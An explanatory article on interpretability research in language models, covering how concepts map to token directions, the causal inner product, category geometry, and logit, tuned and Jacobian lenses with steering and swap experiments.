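# Concepts without a single-token expression and the limits of token-based geometry in language models

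## What does it mean for a concept to have a token direction?

A large language model reads and writes text in fixed units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In between, it computes with vectors, or long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those vectors encode. Several interpretability methods assign each token a direction in the space of these vectors, then describe a vector by the tokens whose directions are closest to it. This works for "spider", which is a token. It is less clear what it can do for concepts that are not single tokens, such as the past tense, the truth of a statement, or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document, hoping a model will obey them). Researchers who search models for deception or hidden aims are often looking for concepts of this kind.

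Measuring a direction, finding it and naming it are separate tasks. A rule for lengths and angles can give a length to a direction that no known method would find, and researchers can find a direction that nobody can name.

### From a prompt to a probability

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" as a test case. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256, according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming internal directions after vocabulary items. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for a more recent vocabulary. OpenAI built that vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from single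 bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokenizer splits "crookedly" into fragments that include "ook" and "edly", neither of which means anything.

The model then turns each token into a vector, so every position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Layers also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "is" comes to depend on "legs" and "webs". Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the vector at each position has 4,096 entries. This vector starts out encoding little more than the token at its position, and by the top of the stack it encodes the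 model's prediction of the next token.

To get that prediction out, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix (usually after rescaling the vector). The matrix has one row for each token, the token's unembedding vector, so the multiplication yields one score per token. These scores are the logits. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the step from vectors to probabilities like this:

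Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The vector λ(x) is the final residual-stream vector at the last position of x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y. The dot stands for their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is the logit of y. The exponential function turns each logit into a positive number, and the sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the model divides each of these numbers by their sum over the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one.

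For any two tokens, this total cancels out, and what remains is

log [Pr(y₁ | x) / Pr(y₂ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)).

If the logit of "8" exceeds that of "6" by 2, the model gives "8" about 7.4 times the probability of "6", regardless of the other logits. Moving λ(x) along γ("8") − γ("6") raises the odds of "8" relative to "6". The difference between two unembedding vectors is therefore a direction with a known effect on the output, and token-based accounts of concepts start from this fact.

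### Concepts as directions

For Park and her or his fellow writers a concept is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation.

One can change a text from French to English while keeping its meaning, or change the person it describes from a man to a woman. Gender has what may be called an output contrast, a set of token pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If γ("queen") − γ("king") is parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"), and to the difference for every other such pair, then gender has a concept direction, a single direction along which its value changes.

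The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models generally represent concepts this way. Researchers found regularities like the one for gender in the word vectors of smaller networks in 2013, but the name became common much later (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The survey counted two new papers that used the name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. These papers do not all mean the same thing by it. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to be about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis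 Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

Researchers can also find a concept direction without word pairs by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input and predicts a property that humans have labelled. The probe's weights are the direction. Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of property. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is available in the vector, not that the model uses it.

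Steering tests whether a model uses a direction v. The experimenter adds a multiple of v to the residual stream, replacing a vector h with h + αv, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that, at the final layer and under their assumptions, the directions from word pairs, probes and steering are systematically related. They connected these directions through a token-based rule for angles that they call the causal inner product.

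Probes and word pairs require someone to choose the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder can find directions without that choice. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each internal vector from a few active features out of a large dictionary, and each feature has a direction. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model's answers mentioned the bridge more often.

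A feature whose name takes several words can mathematically have its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store as directions, and a linear readout can still recover, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This shows what is possible in a mathematical model, and trained networks may behave differently. Still, it means there is no reason to expect one concept per token, or even one per dimension.

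### Reading the middle layers in words

The formula for Pr(y | x) and the proofs that rest on it hold only at the last layer, so interpreting directions through tokens is exact only there. Probes and steering, however, tend to work best in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues cite an investigation of truthfulness, sycophancy and other properties in a 28-layer model, where both methods worked best at layer 15. Why the middle layers tend to work best is an open problem.

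The simplest way to read tokens from a middle-layer vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix directly, as though the remaining layers did not exist. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applied this method, called the logit lens, to GPT-2. In the 48-layer version of the model, the earliest readouts were often nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and then words close to the final prediction. After the fragment "aut", the readout was "oreceptor" for a while before it became "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive".

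The logit lens works, when it does, because each layer passes on its input and adds an update, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. But as nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still make exactly the same predictions, and the lens would then show gibberish. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and introduced a tuned lens that learns a correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens instead gives each token a direction at each layer, computed from that layer's average effect on current and later token scores.

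"Token direction" means slightly different things in different methods. At the output, it is γ(y). The logit lens uses γ(y) at every layer, while the Jacobian lens computes a separate direction for y at each layer.

When the Jacobian lens is applied to the spider prompt, "spider" appears in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component of the vectors with an "ant" component changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. The lens had identified a step in the computation in plain English, without training any probes. Results like this make it tempting to read every internal vector in words.

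A lens ranks tokens for any vector, so some token always comes first, even if the vector encodes something that no token names. The top tokens can also omit much of what the vector encodes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present. Probes on the residual stream recovered almost every property of the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The logits for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information relevant to the answer, such as how blurred the image was. Probes given more of the logits recovered more properties of the object, so some of the information missing from a short list of top tokens is still present further down the ranking.

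### Three ways to lack a token

"Prompt injection" has no single-token name. In a lens readout, it appears as "prompt" and "injection", separate entries in a ranked list that the reader has to connect. Whether a concept has a single-token name can be checked in the tokenizer's vocabulary, without any experiment on the model. The answer can differ between models, since a larger vocabulary may have one token for a name that a smaller one splits. Even without a single-token name, a model may well have a single direction for prompt injection, which a probe could locate and steering could use.

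Truthfulness has a name, but no pair of output tokens distinguishes truthful text from untruthful text. "True" and "false" have their own tokens, and the difference between their unembedding vectors is a direction, but it is the direction for writing "true" rather than "false". The truthful continuation is sometimes "false", as it is after "The claim that the earth is flat is". Park, Choe and Veitch assume that one can read the value of a concept off the output token, as "king" implies male, but this assumption fails for truth. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is flat", in which no single token is the untruthful one, because even "flat" is accurate in many other sentences.

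They also object that token pairs are ambiguous even where they exist, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. This objection seems weaker, because the definition requires one direction shared by all the pairs, and other pairs, such as "man" and "woman", don't differ in card rank. But no collection of token pairs can isolate truthfulness. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of whether a text is about an animal, a concept with no natural opposite. These are arguments about language and what the definition requires. Probing and steering experiments are needed to find out whether a model nevertheless has a direction for truth.

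Small numbers have names, but the direction a model uses for a number may not match the direction of its token. The experimenters who swapped "spider" for "ant" also swapped token directions for countries, months, animals and number words, and checked whether the answers to several different questions changed to match. Countries swapped most reliably. Number words swapped poorly, and their token directions were also the least present in the residual stream before the swap. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations. The model may handle small integers outside the representations that the lens picks up, or it may have a direction for each number that differs from the direction of the number's token. The swaps do not show which is correct. Evidence on whether a concept has a token direction has to come from experiments on a particular model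 at particular layers. A token's absence from the readout does not show that the model isn't using the concept, because the model may represent it in another form.

A concept can pass two of these tests and fail the other. The past tense has a single-token name, "past", and many output pairs, such as "walk" and "walked". In one of the Claude experiments, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top tokens.

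## How is a geometry of concepts built from single tokens?

Comparing two concept directions requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring angles. A language model's training objective does not favour the ordinary dot product, though it is the obvious choice. If someone multiplied the first entry of every unembedding vector by ten and divided the first entry of every final residual-stream vector by ten, every logit and prediction would stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors would change.

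Park and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the causal inner product, state this generally. For any invertible matrix A and fixed vector β, replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the two matrices cancel in each logit and β adds the same amount to all logits. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between them. Park and colleagues instead fix the angles by meaning, requiring two concepts to have orthogonal directions if they can vary independently.

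### Concepts that the next token settles

In this framework, a concept W is a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next token. Its two values, 0 and 1, have a fixed order, so male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite directions. Changing only W turns one token, Y(0), into another, Y(1), such as "king" into "queen". These counterfactual pairs make up the concept's output contrast.

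Two concepts are causally separable if a token exists for every combination of their values. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once. Separability depends on which combinations words can express, not on how often they express them, so gender and language would still be separable if most French texts were about men.

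On the output side, W has a direction u(W), its unembedding representation, if γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of u(W) for every one of its pairs. The log-odds between the two tokens of a pair are then

log [Pr(Y(1) | x) / Pr(Y(0) | x)] = α λ(x) · u(W),

where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. This makes u(W) a linear probe for the concept, and in one respect a better one than a trained probe. With French texts that were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender could learn to treat French as a clue. The direction u(W) could not, because it comes only from pairs that differ in gender.

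On the context side, W has an embedding representation v(W). Consider "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text makes a female next word more likely and, ideally, leaves the odds for every separable concept unchanged. If the differences λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) for all such pairs of texts are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is v(W). It follows that

v(W) · u(W) > 0, and v(W) · u(Z) = 0 for every Z separable from W.

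Adding v(W) to λ(x) therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king", as steering should.

### One inner product for both sides

It is hard to find two prompts whose effects differ on only one concept, so v(W) is difficult to estimate directly. The causal inner product provides a way to compute v(W) from u(W).

Any inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb for some symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The inner product is causal if ⟨u(W), u(Z)⟩ = 0 for all separable concepts W and Z. Then Mu(W) has a positive dot product with u(W) and a zero dot product with every u(Z), the two conditions v(W) must meet. If there are enough separable concepts, only one direction meets both conditions, so Mu(W) must equal v(W) up to scale. The same matrix therefore converts the direction for reading a concept into the direction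 for changing it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds its account of concepts on the resulting unified space.

The theorem assumes that, in a space of d dimensions, for each concept there are d − 1 other separable concepts whose directions, together with its own, span the whole space. This is an idealisation, because LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the original experiments, has 4,096 dimensions, and Park and colleagues looked at only 27 concepts.

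It would also take thousands of concept directions to find M by brute force. Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary instead. Draw a token uniformly at random. Learning that it is French gives away almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman, so v(W) · γ and v(Z) · γ should be uncorrelated across the vocabulary for separable W and Z. (In real text they may well correlate, which is why the draw is from the vocabulary.) Now let the columns of a matrix G be the output-side directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length one. Because they are orthogonal, GᵀMG is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Because their values are uncorrelated,

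Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how their entries vary together across the vocabulary, and D is some diagonal matrix with positive entries. If D is the identity, then Cov(γ) equals M⁻¹, and the inner product is

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ u′.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D, which leaves d numbers free. The entries of D⁻¹ are the variances of v(W) · γ across the vocabulary, so setting D to the identity treats all concepts, such as capitalisation and gender, as equally variable. A different D would keep the concept directions in G orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ and leave each steering direction unchanged, but it would change the relative lengths of the concepts and the angles between vectors that mix several concepts. Within the theory, therefore, a claim that two concepts are orthogonal has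 better support than a claim that one is longer than the other.

### What the length of a change measures

The matching formula for changes to the final residual-stream vector uses the covariance matrix itself. Since v = Cov(γ)⁻¹u, substituting u = Cov(γ)v turns uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹u′ into vᵀCov(γ)v′. The squared length of a change Δ is then ΔᵀCov(γ)Δ.

This quantity has a concrete meaning. Adding Δ to the vector changes the logit of each token y by Δ · γ(y). Write E for the average over the vocabulary and μ for the average unembedding vector. Then

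Var[Δ · γ(y)] = E[(Δ · (γ(y) − μ))²]

= Δᵀ E[(γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ] Δ = Δᵀ Cov(γ) Δ.

The squared length of Δ is the variance of the logit changes it causes across the vocabulary. Nguyen and Leng write this length as ‖CΔ‖/√n, where C is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted and n is the number of tokens. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

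The variance gives every token the same weight, however unlikely the token is in context. A Δ that raised one logit by 10 and left the other 31,999 in LLaMA-2's vocabulary unchanged would have a length of about 0.06, although it would multiply that token's odds against any other by about 22,000. Raising half of the logits by 1 and lowering the rest by 1 would give a length of 1, but would multiply the odds between two tokens by 7.4 at most. The length measures how widely a change spreads over the logits, so it is a poor guide to how much the model's next prediction will change.

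### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used 641 token pairs covering 27 concepts. Most of the concepts came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing word vectors, and ChatGPT-4 supplied the pairs for eight. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, four pairs of languages, and common words against rarer synonyms ("bad" and "terrible"). Plurals had 63 pairs, male⇒female had 11, and pronoun⇒possessive ("he" and "his") had four. They had to exclude words that the tokenizer splits, such as "princess", which becomes "prin" and "cess". Some of the remaining words added noise, such as the French word "est" (east), which is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen".

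Park and colleagues estimated each u(W) as the average difference over the concept's pairs, then compared each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did; the exception was thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats"). This test is easier to pass than completing analogies. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one analogy benchmark but less than 30 per cent on the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

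Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated causal inner product, and the exceptions generally made sense. Verb forms overlapped with each other, as did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules while German capitalises all nouns. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, though word frequency overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the dot product did not.

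The directions also worked as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction, built from 35 pairs of single words, separated random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the passages were ordinary text and were not used to build the direction.

To steer the model, Park and colleagues computed v(W) as Cov(γ)⁻¹u(W) and added this vector, scaled by up to 0.4, to the final vectors of 15 prompts that "king" would most naturally complete, such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely continuation of "Long live the", and at higher strengths "king" fell out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely continuation at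 a strength of 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen".

The fifteen prompts provide less evidence than they seem to, because the addition happens directly before the unembedding. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" therefore change by the same amount after any prompt, namely the strength of the addition times v(W) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")). The experiment confirms that this amount is positive and that the corresponding amount for capitalisation is close to zero. The most likely word depends on the prompt, so the lists of most likely words provide some further information.

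### Categories built from word lists

No token stands to "dog" as "queen" stands to "king" if the concept is whether something is an animal. In their 2025 work on categories and hierarchies, Park and colleagues therefore replace the pairs with a list of words for each category. They first transform every unembedding vector into

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ).

Statisticians call this step whitening. It gives every direction the same variance across the vocabulary and turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product.

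The next step is to compute the mean m and covariance matrix S of the whitened vectors for tokens that name animals. The category's direction is S⁺m, scaled to length one, where S⁺ is a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse, which S may lack). Multiplying by S⁺ favours directions in which the animal tokens' vectors vary little. The category vector ℓ(animal) points in the direction of S⁺m, and its length is the average projection of the animal tokens onto that direction. Ideally, all animal tokens have this projection and all other tokens have a projection of zero.

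A contrast such as male⇒female has only a direction, but ℓ(animal) also has a length, so it makes sense to subtract one category vector from another. The main prediction is that ℓ(animal) is orthogonal to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal), because going from "animal" to "mammal" adds detail without making the thing any more of an animal. Sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. In *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, Park, Choe and colleagues show that this holds if every possible division of probability among the siblings is produced by some vector. They tested these predictions in a Gemma model on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories.

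### Assumption or means of estimation?

The framework's definitions depend on single tokens. It assumes that the next token determines a concept's value, and both Y(0) and Y(1) need their own unembedding vectors. Causal separability is also defined in terms of these tokens. Even v(W), which comes from whole texts, is defined by the odds between such tokens. The theorems don't apply to a concept that has no counterfactual pairs.

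Averaging over eleven pairs gives an estimate of one direction for gender, so losing "princess" only makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The covariance matrix needs no pairs or list of concepts, since it is computed from the entire vocabulary. With this matrix, one can compute ΔᵀCov(γ)Δ for any Δ, including the difference between a model's activations on two long prompts, which Nguyen and Leng use in place of token pairs.

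A category vector is built from a list of words and does not need opposites, but every word on the list must be a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) objects that this requirement excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and studies multi-token names in the middle layers instead.

### What "king" and "queen" have in common with other pairs

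*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues for the 2025 ICLR conference, raises the same objection as Nguyen and Leng, that "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender. In the strict theory, the other word pairs rule out these other differences, but the averages used in the experiments remove them less completely. If each pair's other differences are unrelated to those of the rest, averaging n pairs shrinks them to 1/√n of their size. About 30 per cent remains with the 11 pairs for gender, and half with the four pairs for pronouns.

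Averaging cannot remove a feature that all the pairs share. One of the 27 concepts consists of five pairs like "able" and "unable", so its direction might encode negation, the prefix "un", or some of each. Adding pairs like "possible" and "impossible", which negate without that prefix, would help resolve this, but adding more pairs with "un" would not. The ambiguity is a problem for grammatical concepts because their pairs often share a spelling change.

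### When orthogonality comes for free

The more serious objection from Golechha and colleagues is that almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening makes this problem worse because it spreads the token vectors out as evenly as possible.

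A longer version of the blog post illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters whose whitened vectors are exactly orthogonal. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". These categories are meaningless, but they pass the test for a hierarchy. The recipe for category vectors gives the average of the three letter vectors for "blegg" and the vector of a for "lant". If the letter vectors have length one, the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself, so "blegg" is orthogonal to the difference between the two category vectors. (The post uses a sum for "blegg", which would make its dot product with the difference −2 instead of 0, but the example works with the average that the recipe specifies.) Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so the result would hold only approximately for them.

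Golechha and colleagues then ran the original code on cases where it should not find the same geometry. Words for joy were orthogonal to sadness, much as mammals were in the animal hierarchy. Categories that each contained about a hundred random objects formed simplices. The animal categories also formed simplices when a random, untrained matrix replaced the unembedding matrix.

The result for joy and sadness is weaker evidence against the category framework than the other results, including the one for random categories. Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions, and they worry that otherwise one cannot steer a model in both directions. But in the category framework, the direction from sadness to joy is ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness), which exists whether or not the two vectors are orthogonal.

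Park replied that random categories pass the orthogonality test because their word lists overlap. If the child category is {dog, sandwich, running} and its parent is {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}, all the child's words are on the parent's list, and this inclusion is enough to produce orthogonality. He then broke the inclusion by splitting the data used to estimate each vector. After the split, the real categories were still orthogonal but the random ones were not.

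Lee and colleagues find the contrast with a random baseline unconvincing because a random parent is bound to fail the test. In high dimensions, ℓ(mammal) has a dot product near zero with a random vector r, so r · (ℓ(mammal) − r) is about −‖r‖², which is never zero. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the real categories pass. For ℓ(animal) to be orthogonal to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal), the dot product of the two category vectors must equal the squared length of ℓ(animal), while unrelated vectors in high dimensions would have a dot product near zero. If the real categories still pass once the word lists no longer nest, mammal words must share something with other animal words. That would be a real finding about the model's vocabulary, though a more modest one than a special geometry of hierarchies.

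*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) proposes that this hierarchical geometry comes simply from which words appear together in text. Words close together in a hierarchy tend to appear near similar words. The paper uses these statistics alone to predict that the directions along which word vectors vary most will separate broad categories, while directions with less variation will separate finer ones. The prediction holds for word2vec, a method of making word vectors that is much simpler than a language model, and extends well to the vectors of language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

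### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

If near-orthogonality is easy to get, the informative cases are those that deviate from it. With this in mind, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in *When Language Representations Interact*. For each of the 28 language pairs, they collected translations that were single tokens in the model's vocabulary. They tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

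Most pairs of languages had a stable direction, though the one for Dutch and Swedish was weak. Contrasts without a language in common, such as English⇒French and German⇒Spanish, were mostly close to orthogonal, and Marinov and colleagues found that the deviations followed known relationships between languages. The Italian⇒Portuguese direction, for example, partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, which a direction specific to Italian and Portuguese should not do. For contrasts that share a language, overlap alone is not evidence of such relationships, because English⇒French and English⇒German would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the languages were all equally far apart.

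The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron, as the theory of categories predicts. Four random points would also form one, so the shape is weak evidence for the theory. Closely related languages also lay nearer to each other within it, which is stronger evidence. When Marinov and colleagues added the directions to the final vectors, the odds between translations shifted for many concepts, but this gave them only limited control over the language the model wrote in.

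## How much of a concept's representation do token directions carry?

The causal inner product and the category vectors apply to the last layer. The Jacobian lens provides token directions for the middle layers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also split the vectors of known concepts into a part built from token directions and a remainder, and tested the effect of each part. The token part was small but produced most of the effect they measured.

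### Tracing a small change to the output

A slight change to the residual-stream vector h at one position in a middle layer affects the final vectors at that position and the positions after it. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes it. The entry in row i and column k is the rate at which the i-th entry of the final vector changes with the k-th entry of h.

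The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt because the same change can have different effects in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the effect that holds in general, so they averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)].

Here t is the position of the change, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E averages over positions and passages. Each layer has its own J. To read a vector, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with J and then applies the model's usual last steps:

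lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that comes before it, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, the logit of token y is γ(y) · (Jh). This equals j(y) · h, with

j(y) = Jᵀγ(y).

The vector j(y) is the token's direction at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the same expression, with the linear part of the rescaling included in γ(y). It shows that j(y) is the direction in which a small step raises the token's score most, averaged over contexts.

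Since J covers later positions, j("spider") reflects whatever makes the model likely to write "spider" at some point, even if another word comes next. But J is also an average over contexts, so a direction that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others can have an average effect close to zero, however much the model uses it.

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens where J is the identity matrix. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by fitting the model's final prediction. In one example, the model answers "red" after an intermediate step, "Mars", that it does not output. From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens already gave "red" 38 per cent of the way through the model. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" before that.

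Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why the Jacobian and tuned lenses differ in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. The tuned lens learns which final vector usually follows from h, so its readout includes results that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change to h that is too small to set off that further computation. On six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps, the Jacobian lens ranked those steps higher than the logit and tuned lenses did, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Its advantage over the logit lens seems to come mostly from later positions because, as Nanda points out, versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

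### Which vectors belong to the J-space?

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the token directions typically span the whole space. Any vector is then a weighted sum of token directions, so that property can't separate token-related content from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to sums of at most k token directions with no negative weights, where k is usually no higher than 25. To split a vector, they use gradient pursuit, which adds token directions step by step to get as close to the vector as it can. The resulting sum is the vector's J-space component, and the rest is the remainder.

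The split into token directions is not unique. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional space, the tokens a, b and c have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) is twice c's direction, and also twice a's direction plus twice b's. Preferring short sums favours c here, but with a hundred thousand overlapping directions, many short sums can fit almost equally well. Gradient pursuit chooses among them greedily and separately at each layer. When Gurnee and colleagues traced a calculation with the intermediate result 21, the method sometimes picked "26", "29" or the fragment "twent" at layers where "21" was still forming.

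Ranking tokens by their dot products with the vector gives a different list, usually with more near-synonyms. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both lists for the directions it studies. Neither is the single correct list of what a vector encodes.

### Exchanging "spider" for "ant"

The spider experiment used a lens-coordinate swap. This starts from the best approximation of h as a sum of the two token directions,

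a j("spider") + b j("ant"),

and exchanges the coefficients a and b. Everything in h outside these two directions stays the same. The new vector is

h′ = h + (a − b)(j("ant") − j("spider")).

A swap is therefore a form of steering along the direction j("ant") − j("spider"), the middle-layer counterpart of γ("queen") − γ("king"). The size of the step depends on how much more present "spider" is than "ant" in the vector being edited, so the swap changes almost nothing when the difference is small.

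Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model must infer an unstated fact to recall another. When they swapped the unstated fact for a different one, the answer that fitted the new fact ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

j("spider") might overlap with j("8"), in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, applied over different ranges of layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

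Nanda considers whether the model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction to get "Paris", without computing "France" as a separate step. He finds this unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth. But when he repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts. In those cases, a successful swap of the intermediate is weaker evidence that the model computes it as a separate step.

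### Two experiments that split a concept

Even when a token direction works, the rest of the concept's representation may also have an effect. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues first estimated concept vectors without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the residual-stream vector just before its response, and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space component of 16 token directions and a remainder.

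In the reporting task, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The experimenters swapped the chosen item for another, using either the J-space components of the two concept vectors or the remainders of those vectors. They rescaled every change to the same length and counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

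The other experiment used 90 two-hop prompts. To get the vector for an intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediate concepts. They split each vector using up to 25 token directions, and counted a swap as successful only if the new answer ranked first. In both experiments, they also repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant token coordinates at their original values.

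| | Reporting task | Two-hop prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept vector in the J-space | 6–7% (median) | 10–15% (typical) |
| Success with the J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, token coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |
| Success with the concepts' own token directions | 88% | 60% |

The reporting result also held when the experimenters added a concept to the vectors for the user's message and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Adding the J-space component led to a correct report nearly as often as adding the concept's own token direction, while adding the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

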